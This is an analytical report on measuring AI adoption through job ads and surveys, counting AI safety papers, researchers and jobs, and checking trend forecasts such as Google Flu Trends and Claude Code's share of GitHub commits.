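The share of job postings that mention AI can also rise because employers advertise fewer other jobs. At the end of 2025, the number of Indeed ads that mentioned AI was 134% above its February 2020 level but still below its early 2022 peak. The AI share was at a record high only because total postings had fallen much more than AI postings since that peak.

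### Counting firms instead of ads

An analyst can measure how widely AI has spread by the share of firms that have posted at least one job ad mentioning AI. In the United States, this share rose from about 2% in 2018 to 5.7% in November 2025, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Almost 90% of ads mentioning AI come from 1% of firms. Among the 1% of firms with the most job ads, 49.9% mentioned AI at least once in 2025, compared with 1.3% of firms in the bottom third.

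Part of this gap arises because firms that post more ads have more chances to mention AI. Suppose every ad at every firm had a 1% chance of mentioning AI. A firm with three ads would then have a 3% chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm with 100 ads would have a 63% chance. Longer papers are more likely to contain a marker word for the same reason. Hiring Lab measures firm size by number of ads, so its comparison can't separate large firms' interest in AI from the effect of posting more ads.

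### Do the ads match what firms report?

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks businesses directly about their AI use, contacting each business in a sample of about 1.2 million every 12 weeks. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve economists, compares the survey with Lightcast's job ads. In 2025, 5.5% of firms had an AI-related posting, while 10% of the survey's respondents said they had used AI in the previous two weeks. Even if every firm with an AI ad was using AI, the ads would have identified only about half of the firms using AI.

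The true fraction is probably lower. Lightcast's data includes only firms that advertise jobs, whereas the Census Bureau also surveys businesses that aren't hiring. Firms that advertise are probably larger on average, and larger firms use AI more, so a comparison limited to firms that advertise would likely show a wider gap.

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's survey question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". It now covers AI used in "any of its business functions", so a furniture maker that uses a chatbot only for marketing would now answer yes. With the new wording, the share of firms using AI was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Joining the old and new series would make AI use appear to nearly double within weeks. Indeed's 5.7% of firms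 would be only about a third of AI users under the new definition.

The ads also show slower growth than the survey. Under the survey's old wording, the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). On Indeed, the share of firms with an AI ad grew by about 46% over nearly two years, from the start of 2024 to the end of 2025.

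Job postings are better at showing who uses AI most. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found much higher AI use in large firms and knowledge-intensive industries. In Lightcast's data, AI skills appear in 13.2% of postings in the information sector, which includes software and media, but in only 1.3% in agriculture, forestry and fishing. Measured adoption also depends on whether firms or workers are counted. In the working paper, 18% of firms used AI from November 2025 to January 2026, but those firms employed 32% of workers.

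These comparisons all use totals, which don't show whether the firms that advertise for AI skills are the ones that report using AI. To find out, the Census Bureau would have to match firms' survey answers to their job ads. Researchers could then calculate what share of the firms that report using AI advertise for AI skills (the hit rate) and what share of the other firms do (the false-alarm rate).

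Analysts often use job ads as an early signal of what firms will do next. The survey provides a more direct signal because businesses also report whether they expect to use AI within six months. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% expected to use AI, and just over 21% reported using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed, a technology news site.

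### Do firms that adopt AI post fewer jobs?

Liu and Webber's main question was whether AI adoption reduces hiring. They used data from September 2023 to November 2025 and stopped there because of the new survey wording. Their model, slightly simplified, is:

log(postings) = β × earlier AI adoption + firm or industry effects + month effect + error

The month effect removes seasonal patterns and economy-wide changes. A negative β would mean that heavier adopters went on to post fewer jobs. The analysis uses adoption 1, 3, 6 and 12 months earlier, because nobody knows how long an effect would take to appear.

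They measured AI adoption in 72 industries by the share of firms that reported using AI in the Census survey, and in about 1.05 million individual firms by the share of each firm's earlier job ads that asked for AI or machine learning experience. They found no fall in postings with either measure, and the only statistically significant results were small and positive.

Among individual firms, the estimate for adoption one month earlier was 0.082, which means a firm that asked for AI experience in all its ads would post about 8% more jobs the next month than if it had asked for it in none. But on average, firms asked for it in only 1.6% of their ads, so the implied increase was about 0.13%. Liu and Webber consider this effectively zero, and think the small positive link more plausibly reflects the kinds of firms that invest in AI.

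The industry results are much less precise. With adoption measured six months earlier, the standard error is large enough that an industry where 10% of firms use AI could have posted anywhere from about 4% fewer to 3% more jobs than one where none do, so a modest decline could have gone undetected.

The measure for individual firms misses any firm that adopts AI and stops hiring as a result, because that firm posts no ads asking for AI skills. Months without postings may also be missing from the data, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. The sample has about seven monthly observations per firm over 27 months, which suggests that it leaves out many of them. If so, a firm that stopped hiring would drop out of the sample instead of counting as a decline.

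Liu and Webber point out that a firm that asks for AI experience probably uses AI more intensively than most. They also studied total postings, which could stay level if firms hired less for some occupations and more for others. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, found little sign in Lightcast data that postings had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. But Liu and Webber cite a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that found falling employment among entry-level workers in occupations where AI mainly automates the work. The Maryland researchers, by contrast, found that entry-level jobs had risen to 12.6% of all postings in 2025. Both results can be true, because the Maryland share covers the whole economy and could rise while openings in the most exposed occupations fell.

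### AI as a fashionable word

Many ads mention AI without asking for any AI skill. Indeed Hiring Lab studied several hundred thousand ads from July 2024 to June 2025 that contained at least one of 591 AI keywords. Software grouped the text around each mention into 27 themes, which the researchers merged into five categories.

| What the ad discusses | Share of ads mentioning AI |
|---|---|
| Developing AI or using it directly | 52% |
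| AI tools for recruiting | 14% |
| Matching trucks with loads | 1% |
| No clear theme | about 25% |

The remaining ads concerned systems design or AI-powered services. In food preparation, 95% of the AI mentions were about recruiting, as when a restaurant tells applicants to use an automated hiring platform. Such a mention is good evidence that the restaurant has adopted AI, but it doesn't show what skills a cook needs.

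The group with no clear theme includes phrases such as "we are an AI-first company", which companies may use to impress investors or applicants. It also includes everything the software couldn't place elsewhere, so some of these ads may describe real uses of AI in unusual terms. If 52% of AI mentions in late 2025 still concerned developing or using AI, Indeed's 4.2% would fall to about 2.2%, close to Lightcast's share for the year.

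### Ads without a vacancy

Some employers advertise jobs they don't intend to fill soon, perhaps to collect résumés or to look as if they are growing. Lightcast warns that postings measure recruitment marketing and aren't the same as vacancies. Its 60-day rule can make the problem worse, because an ad that a company keeps reposting to collect résumés counts again every two months.

These "ghost" ads distort the AI share only if they are more or less common among AI jobs than among others. If 20% of ordinary ads and 40% of AI ads had no vacancy behind them, Lightcast's 2.56% would correspond to 1.9% of real vacancies. The 40% is invented, but the rate might be higher for AI jobs, since employers have a reason to appear active in AI.

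Comparisons with official data are only partly reassuring. Lightcast says its monthly total has averaged 99.1% of the government's estimate of US job openings since 2013. But some vacancies in construction and food preparation never appear online, and ghost ads could offset them in the total. *How well do online job postings match national sources*, an OECD comparison of four countries, found that Lightcast's data matched official figures considerably better by region than by occupation or industry. That is a drawback for measuring AI, because AI jobs are concentrated in certain occupations and industries.

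### Ads written by AI

Employers can now ask a chatbot to write a job ad, which could change the count of AI postings even if the jobs stay the same. The chatbot may add fashionable skills that the employer didn't ask for. It may also list more skills overall, and a longer list is more likely to include one from the AI list. Lightcast's description of its method mentions no correction for this.

Researchers could apply the control-word test that Saad and Ting used on astronomy papers to job ads. They could choose ordinary skills unrelated to AI, such as bookkeeping or forklift driving, and check whether ads for the same occupation have begun to list more of them. If they have, longer ads probably explain part of the rise in mentions of AI skills.

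Lightcast identifies duplicate ads by comparing the title, company and location instead of the full text, so it is less likely to count a rewritten ad as a new job. But if a chatbot gave the same job a different title on each site, Lightcast could count it several times.

### Adopting AI without hiring for it

Magrini (2025), in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, notes that some employers train existing staff without posting ads, while others consider AI skills too common to mention. A company can also buy accounting software that includes AI without thinking of its use as a skill.

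The second group could eventually reverse the trend. Hatton and Lowney compare AI with email, once a valuable skill and now one that employers take for granted. If AI follows the same path, mentions in job ads will rise while it is new, then fall as nearly everyone starts using it. An analyst who relied on ads would mistake that widespread use for a decline in adoption.

### What AI companies' own openings reveal

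Job ads can also provide clues about the companies that build AI, though here the details of individual ads are more useful than the total number of ads. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the openings at four leading companies in early March 2026.

| Share of open roles, March 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
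|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles | 31% | 28% |
| The same, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Research | 12% | 7% |

Much of the growth in sales roles was in technical jobs helping customers use AI. Denain and Hutcheson infer that customers are struggling to make full use of the products. But the companies would also need more of these people if they had more large customers, and the ads are consistent with both explanations.

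The ads revealed more about new products. OpenAI had 15 openings for a consumer device, and the descriptions suggested a portable, battery-powered product that had a camera and could run AI models on the device itself. OpenAI also had seven openings in robotics and 21 for designing its own chips, while Anthropic had no chip design openings. Google DeepMind's nine robotics openings suggested a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

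A company with a low share of research openings may still do a lot of research. OpenAI's 21 chip roles were 3% of its openings, which implies about 700 openings in total, with about 50 in research. One listing for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or to none, and a count of openings doesn't show how many researchers the company already employs. The same applies to safety and alignment roles. Job ads also depend on corporate structure. Google's existing sales staff sell DeepMind's models, so DeepMind's own ads reveal little about sales.

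In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) used the same approach for six Chinese companies in June 2026. ByteDance advertised for someone to speed up its models with Nvidia's software, and in another ad gave priority to people who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. It was therefore still using Nvidia chips and looking into alternatives, but the ads didn't show how much computing it did on each. DeepSeek and Moonshot advertised jobs connected with their own data centers. The researchers also looked for signs that Chinese companies were renting computing power abroad, which would matter for US export controls, and found none. The absence of such ads is weak evidence, though, because a company can arrange something sensitive without advertising for it.

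In one case the researchers could check the ads against financial reports. MiniMax was hiring in San Francisco and many other cities outside mainland China, while Z.ai appeared less focused on foreign markets. This matched the reports for 2025, when MiniMax earned 73% of its revenue abroad and Z.ai earned 9.8%.

Other comparisons depend more on how the researchers handled missing information. The American companies asked for an average of 5.5 years of experience and the Chinese companies for 1.6. The Chinese average was 3.4 years among postings that gave an explicit number, so nearly half of the gap came from counting some postings without a number as requiring no experience.

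Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, last updated on 25 November 2026. Researchers could use it to see how long each posting stayed up and whether the products hinted at in the March ads ever appeared.

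## Counting alignment research and the people who do it

Papers and job ads are also the main public evidence of how much AI safety expertise exists. Analysts have counted papers on AI safety, people at organizations that specialize in it, and job openings. These counts have grown at very different rates, and each depends on what the analyst includes in the field.

### What counts as safety research

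Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Safety research is broader and also covers, for example, stopping people from misusing AI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all". Its analysis covered robustness (whether a system still works under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and reward learning (having a system learn what people want).

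Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counts conference papers using a narrower definition of safety: work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Papers on discrimination go under ethics, and papers on the robustness of narrow models go under reliability. A researcher's 2020 paper on ways to fool an image classifier would therefore count under reliability, while her 2025 paper on ways to fool a chatbot would count under safety.

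CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts any research focused on making AI systems do their job in real use with few harmful side effects. ETO includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but excludes arguments about what fairness means and most policy research.

### An AI model reads 55,794 abstracts

The most detailed count covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 to 2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

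| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The last row leaves out the largest of the three conferences, so the rise from 744 to 999 understates the growth. According to Silva's figures, ICLR and ICML together accepted 7,033 papers in 2025. If 6.1% of those were about safety, the number of safety papers at the two conferences more than doubled, from about 430 in 2025 to 999 in 2026.

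The model classified only 0.3% of 2019 papers as safety, so few papers from that year can be false positives. Later papers are harder to classify because many more of them study chatbots, and the distinction between a safety paper and one about made-up answers is unclear.

Silva's count supports the trend. It covers 69,290 papers at ten conferences and gives safety shares of 1.5% for 2023, 4.0% for 2024 and 6.4% for 2025, all within half a percentage point of the figures above. But 59% of Silva's papers come from the same three conferences, and both definitions focus on advanced models. The match shows that different instructions to a language model produce a similar result, but not that the definition is right.

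### What the safety papers study

| Topic | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting deliberate attacks) | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7% |
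| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2% |
| Safety of several interacting AI systems | 45 | 2% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1% |
| Theory of agents | 27 | 1% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1% |
| Five other topics | 27 | 1% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned, was one of the five smallest topics, with nine papers.

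The total depends heavily on which of these topics one counts. Someone who worries mainly about AI systems that deceive people or escape their control might count only papers on scheming, control, monitoring, tests for dangerous capabilities, and models that researchers deliberately misalign to study them. There are 156 such papers, or 0.3% of all those accepted in eight years. This narrower count leaves out interpretability and oversight research that may help against the same dangers.

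### Most of the growth came from outside specialist groups

The researchers who built the classification also searched the safety papers for names on a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. They could get the full text of 954 of the 999 papers from 2026, and 150 of those (16%) included at least one of the names in an author's affiliation or in the acknowledgments.

In 2019 the figure was five out of nine, but nine papers are too few to establish a trend, so the totals are more useful. Over all eight years, about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had such a link, which implies that about a third did before 2026. The share has therefore roughly halved, even though specialist groups publish more papers every year.

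The list can't include every organization, and its creators estimate that their search missed around 10% of affiliations. Even if it missed a fifth of them in 2026, the share would still be below 20%. Counts of people at specialist organizations will therefore leave out most of the people who wrote recent safety papers.

### Why 8.3% and 2% can both be right

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. This share is much lower than the 8.3% figure, even though ETO uses the broader definition.

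The two counts differ mainly in the years they cover. From 2019 to 2023, safety made up 0.9% of papers at the three conferences, less than half of ETO's figure, as one would expect from a narrower definition. The conference share jumped in 2024, after ETO's data ended.

ETO also covers a far larger body of work. Its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that nearly 200,000 articles from 2019 to 2024 applied AI to medicine, about a tenth of all AI research in English. An article about reading X-rays adds to the total but usually not to the safety count. Safety's share also depends on which authors are counted. Using ETO data, the news site Semafor reports that safety accounted for 5% of AI papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021.

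The medical figure implies about 2 million AI articles in all for 2019–2024. In ETO's data for those years, 11,829 safety articles had an American author, 21% of the safety total. That implies about 56,000 safety articles, or just under 3% of AI research. The share has probably risen, but all these inputs are rounded.

Comparisons between editions can also mislead. The American share of safety articles was 40% for 2017–2022 in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, then 30% for 2018–2023 and 21% for 2019–2024 in later editions. Those percentages imply that the number of American articles fell from about 13,500 to 11,829 between the last two editions. Yet the newer data show American output growing by 66% from 2019 to 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the number. ETO improved its data on authors' affiliations in the meantime, which is a more likely explanation than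 a decline in American safety research.

The accuracy of the 2% figure is also uncertain. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labeled 2,806 articles by hand to develop a classifier. Other researchers independently labeled 256 of them and agreed with the staff labels 75% of the time. On test articles, the classifier found 79.8% of the safety articles, and 73.1% of the articles it flagged were about safety.

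Those scores don't apply to AI research as a whole, because ETO chose test articles that were likely to be relevant. The published scores imply that about 31% of the test articles were about safety and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. Across all AI research it flagged only about 2%, so its false-alarm rate there must be much lower. But even if that rate were only 1%, the standard correction would lower the estimated safety share from 2% to about 1.3%.

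### Counting people through their organizations

The most detailed public estimate is that about 400 people worked on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

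For 2025, the author listed about 70 technical and 45 other organizations and used their staff pages, LinkedIn and publications to guess how many people at each worked on safety. Some of the guesses were far off. A reader from one university center put its technical staff at about 18 instead of the 10 listed. A reader from another thought only about a quarter of its 25 people worked on risks from advanced AI. An early version also listed one organization twice.

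The numbers for AI companies are especially uncertain. The list has 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives only upper limits for safety teams at five big AI companies, from under 1% of staff to under 5%. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson roughly estimates that the people focused on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred.

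Growth is harder to estimate than the current total. The author fitted a curve to the technical organizations and got 21% a year, but assumed that every organization had always been as large as it was in 2025. Google DeepMind, for example, enters the data with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This assumption makes the early numbers too high and the growth estimate too low. Doubling from 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025 is growth of 26% a year, but the 2025 list probably includes people the 2022 list missed, which would make growth look too fast. Organizations founded after 2022 employ about 240 of the technical staff.

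### Why papers grew faster than people

Safety papers at the three conferences doubled from 370 in 2024 to 744 in 2025. At its estimated annual growth rate, the technical workforce would have grown by only 26% in that time. From 2022 to 2025, the estimated workforce doubled, while the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold.

Part of the doubling came from growth in the conferences, which accepted 38% more papers in 2025 than in 2024. If safety had kept its 2024 share of 4.2%, there would have been about 509 safety papers in 2025. The other 235 came from the rise in safety's share.

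AI has made papers quicker to write, so higher output per person can help explain why the conferences have grown. But it affects every topic, so it can't explain why the safety share rose, unless AI helped safety researchers more than their colleagues. The rise must come mostly from people new to the subject or from existing work that now counts as safety.

There is good evidence that the field has many newcomers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keyword lists and then a language model to find safety and ethics research among 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They found 9,634 authors whose papers matched only safety keywords, of whom 1,233 (13%) had written more than one such paper.

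This overstates how many people lose interest after one paper. Someone with one paper is more likely than someone with ten to match only safety keywords, and Roytburg and Miller put people who match both safety and ethics keywords in a mixed group. Of the 20,690 people who wrote safety or ethics papers, 22% wrote at least two. Those who started in 2025 also had little time to publish again. Still, a large majority appear only once, as one would expect if many people were trying the subject or helping with a colleague's project.

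Relabeling is harder to measure. Researchers may describe familiar work as safety research because the term attracts attention. Their work can also change category without being relabeled, as when someone who specializes in fooling image classifiers starts working on chatbots.

Comparing broad and narrow definitions partly tests whether work moved from older parts of the field into the study of advanced models. If it did, the narrow share would rise while the broad share stayed flat, which is roughly what happened up to 2023. ETO's broad share was about 2% for both 2017–2022 and 2018–2023, while the narrow conference share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.5% in 2023. But the two counts cover different papers, rounding could hide a change in ETO's figure, and the comparison ends before the biggest jump.

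Researchers could test this more directly by looking up what people who wrote safety papers in 2026 had published before. Earlier papers on attacks against image classifiers would suggest relabeling or a small change of subject, while a background in an unrelated field would suggest that they are newcomers. Researchers could also remove words such as "safety" and "alignment" from the abstracts and run the classifier on them again to see how much the results depend on those words.

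### Safety in job ads

Job ads show growing demand for AI safety work, but employers use the word "safety" for very different jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab searched ads in 22 countries for terms such as "responsible AI", "AI governance" and "AI safety". On average, these terms appeared in 0.9% of AI-related postings in 2025, up from almost none in 2019. About 4% of Indeed's ads mentioned AI at the end of 2025, so about 4 in 10,000 ads of all kinds would contain one of these terms.

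Few of those ads are likely to be for alignment researchers. In the United States, the terms were most common in AI-related ads for legal jobs (3.5%), ahead of research and development (2.3%). Countries with stronger AI regulation didn't have higher shares, and Hiring Lab suggests that some companies use the terms for the sake of their reputation.

LinkedIn's chief executive said in autumn 2026 that AI safety job postings had risen 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. That is much faster than the estimated growth in staff. But the category ranges from technical researchers to policy staff, and the report's examples include an Anthropic analyst who works on child protection. Without the number of postings, it is also unclear how many jobs the 91% rise represents.

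It is hard to infer much about hiring from job ads, even when the job title is precise. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), a page from a company that tracks job boards, shows that by August 2026 OpenAI's ad for "Researcher, Alignment" had been open for 2.0 years and its ad for a researcher in robustness and safety training for 3.2 years. Someone who counted open positions every month would have counted the alignment ad about 24 times.

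### Training programs

Training programs could provide an earlier signal, because people usually apply before they publish or get a job in the field. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programs for people outside the usual university and company routes, most of which require neither a PhD nor earlier machine learning papers. It doesn't count participants, so an analyst estimating the supply of new researchers would also need each cohort's size and the share of graduates who stay in the field.

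These programs already affect the paper counts. The fellowship program MATS led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organization, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Some work that seems to come from established experts is therefore by people still in training, often with experienced mentors. The counting rules favor fellowships, because a fellowship got credit if the acknowledgments mentioned it, while a company got credit only if its authors led the paper. When any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

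### What the counts miss

Much safety research appears in workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts and never reaches a major conference. This probably helps explain why the conference data contain only nine papers on control. Claude compiled another database from papers that cite known safety research. It has close to 4,000 papers since 2020, although it also leaves out most blog posts. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work in its review but concedes that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning topics that people can already write papers about.

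Companies also keep some of their work private. A team that tests a model before release may produce an internal report and a decision to delay, neither of which adds to a paper count. The headcount includes the team's members only if they appear in public sources.

Most of these sources undercount Chinese work. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, the headcount omits several Chinese groups, and Indeed has no data for China, so combining the three doesn't fill the gap. Even without the Chinese-only articles, ETO's count of safety articles with Chinese authors grew by 365% from 2019 to 2024. Tsinghua University ranks second in the world with 588 articles, behind Carnegie Mellon University with 646.

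### Skill or interest?

An accepted paper is some evidence of skill, since these conferences reject 70–80% of submissions. But reviewers judge whether a paper is new and sound, not whether it makes AI safer.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) sets a stricter standard and reports a pilot check of alignment papers. None of the papers' results had been independently verified, and none of the papers on interpretability or on training with human feedback tested the worst case, which matters when a rare failure could be catastrophic. The pilot was small, and other areas of machine learning might do no better. Silva also found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics. These are quick to calculate, but a model can score well on them and still fail in ways they don't cover.

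Citations don't settle the question either. ETO found that the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, but people also cite work because its topic is popular. Publishing repeatedly is probably a better sign of expertise. The 1,233 people with at least two papers and only safety keywords are a more plausible core than all 9,634 authors, though some of the 2,328 repeat authors in the mixed group belong in it too.

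One employer's hiring difficulties suggest that expertise is growing more slowly than the number of papers. METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, had 35 staff in August 2026, up from 31 in the 2025 headcount. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said it could raise the money to grow many times larger but couldn't find enough people, even with salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Business Insider article. Tests for dangerous capabilities, the topic closest to METR's work, account for only 55 of the 2,328 conference papers, so even a large increase in safety papers may add few people with the experience it needs. METR's requirements may be unusual, however, and other employers may find it easier to hire.

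## Forecasts built on activity traces

### What happened to Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate flu levels before the official figures came out. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks the share of doctors' visits that involve flu-like symptoms, but its figures come out one to two weeks late. People search for symptoms as soon as they feel ill, and Google can count searches within a day. Economists call this kind of estimate a nowcast because it predicts the present.

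Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) describe the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They compared 50 million common search queries with several years of CDC records and kept the 45 that matched best. The model then needed only one input, the share of all searches that matched those queries:

log-odds of a flu-related doctor's visit = a + b × log-odds of a flu-related search + error

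On data they had held back for testing, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

The model then underestimated the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, in spring, and Google revised it. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In early 2013 they were about double the CDC's.

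Lazer and colleagues think Google Flu Trends' errors had two main causes. First, Google's team had 50 million candidate search terms and only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance. The team had to throw out searches about high school basketball, which is also played in winter. Second, Google had changed its search engine to suggest related searches, which could increase flu searches even when flu itself had not increased.

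Their comparison of Google Flu Trends with a much simpler model is more useful for AI forecasts. The simpler model used only the CDC's figures from two weeks earlier and the time of year, and its average error was 36% lower. Adding Google's estimates to it cut the error by another 25%, so searches were useful, but only as a supplement to past values. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) describes a model that combines searches with past CDC figures and recalculates their weights every week. This model outperformed both Google's system and a model based on past values alone. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

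### A forecast for Claude Code

Forecasts of AI use are seldom tested with this kind of comparison, but one from 5 February 2026 is specific enough to check. In *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) reported for SemiAnalysis that Claude Code was writing 4% of public commits on GitHub. They predicted that it would account for more than 20% of all daily commits by the end of the year. The 20% covers "all" commits, while the 4% covers only public ones. Outsiders can't search private repositories for signatures, so they can score only a forecast about public commits.

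Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) has two counts that show how fast the share was growing:

| Week of | Public commits | With Claude Code's signature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | 27.7 million | 180,000 | 0.65% |
| 16 March 2026 | 57.8 million | 2.6 million | 4.5% |

The simplest extrapolation assumes that the share keeps growing by the same percentage every week. Between these two weeks it grew by about 8.4% a week, doubling every 8.6 weeks. At that rate it would reach 20% in late July and pass 100% around 10 December, which is impossible.

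An S-shaped (logistic) curve avoids the impossible result. It assumes constant growth in the odds, which here means the ratio of Claude Code's commits to all others:

share ÷ (1 − share) = starting odds × constant growth factor^weeks

In 24 weeks, Claude Code's commits grew 14.4-fold while all others doubled, so the ratio of Claude Code's commits to all others grew 7.2-fold. If both kept growing at those rates, Claude Code's share of all commits would reach 20% in early August and about 58% in the last week of the year.

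SemiAnalysis's forecast was more cautious than either curve. Going from 4% in early February to 20% at the end of December requires doubling only every 20 weeks. SemiAnalysis wrote "at the current trajectory", but growth could slow to less than half its recent rate and still reach 20% by then.

### Why the curves disagree

The exponential and the S-curve reach any given level up to 20% less than two weeks apart. By the end of the year, the exponential gives an impossible figure of more than 100%, while the S-curve gives 58%. Data from early in a rise therefore can't show which curve is right, however well both fit.

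The S-curve also contains an assumption that is easy to overlook, which is that the share will eventually approach 100%. The ceiling for Claude Code's signed commits is surely lower. Some programmers use other tools, some write code themselves, and some remove the signature. The two data points say nothing about where the ceiling is, since a curve with almost any ceiling above 4.5% can pass through both of them exactly:

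| Curve through the same two points | Reaches 20% | Last week of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Late July | 123% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100% | Early August | 58% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 30% | Late September | 26% |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 8% | Never | 7.9% |

Errors in the counts also change the forecast date. The exponential would reach 20% in mid-June if the true number for March was 30% higher than 2.6 million, and in late September if it was 30% lower.

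A third data point, already available, suggested a slowdown. SemiAnalysis reported a share of 4% on 5 February, when the exponential curve gives 2.9%. If its count is comparable with the one from Conffab's source, the share grew only about 2% a week between then and mid-March. The counts may not be comparable, because the two sources could have searched for different marks. By August there was better evidence of a plateau. Nesbitt (2026), in *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*, found that the signed share in important open-source projects had stayed near 5% since March.

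The same caution applies to a forecast by AI World (2026) about pull requests in critical open-source projects. Agents' share of these rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, and AI World calculated that "at this pace" agents would write more of them than people within a year, though it said this seemed unrealistic. On an S-curve that levels off at 100%, the agents' share would pass half in about February 2027, but on one that levels off at 40%, it would never reach half.

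### How the forecast is doing

The latest weekly count of Claude Code's public commits, from the December edition of Amplifying's market report, is 3.8 million for the week of 23 November. Amplifying doesn't publish Claude Code's share of all public commits, so the total has to come from elsewhere. If the total had stayed at its mid-March level of 57.8 million a week, the share would be 6.6%, but it has almost certainly grown. In August, Campbell (2026) reported GitHub's figures in *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*. If public commits also doubled, the share would be 3.3%. If GitHub had about 1.4 billion public commits in September, as the public share of its commits in 2025 implies, the weekly total would be about 320 million and the share 1.2%.

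The numerator is also uncertain. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) shows 11.5 million for Claude Code in the week to 25 October, apparently a count of weekly commits. The Amplifying report for November gives 3 million for the following week. Both sources put Claude Code's pull requests at 1.6 million, so it seems unlikely that commits really fell by three-quarters.

| Weekly commits signed by Claude Code | Public total as in mid-March | Public total doubled | Public total of 320 million |
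|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 million (late November) | 6.6% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 11.5 million (late October) | 19.9% | 9.9% | 3.6% |

Other evidence is mixed. Amplifying's all-time count for Claude Code rose from 177.4 million to 188.2 million between 2 and 30 November, about 2.7 million a week, which fits the lower figure. But its total for all agents grew by about 8 million a week between late August and early November, which is closer to the higher figure. *The AI coding tool index* (2026) found about 4.1 million Claude Code commits in the last week of July, but only 9.4 million in the whole month.

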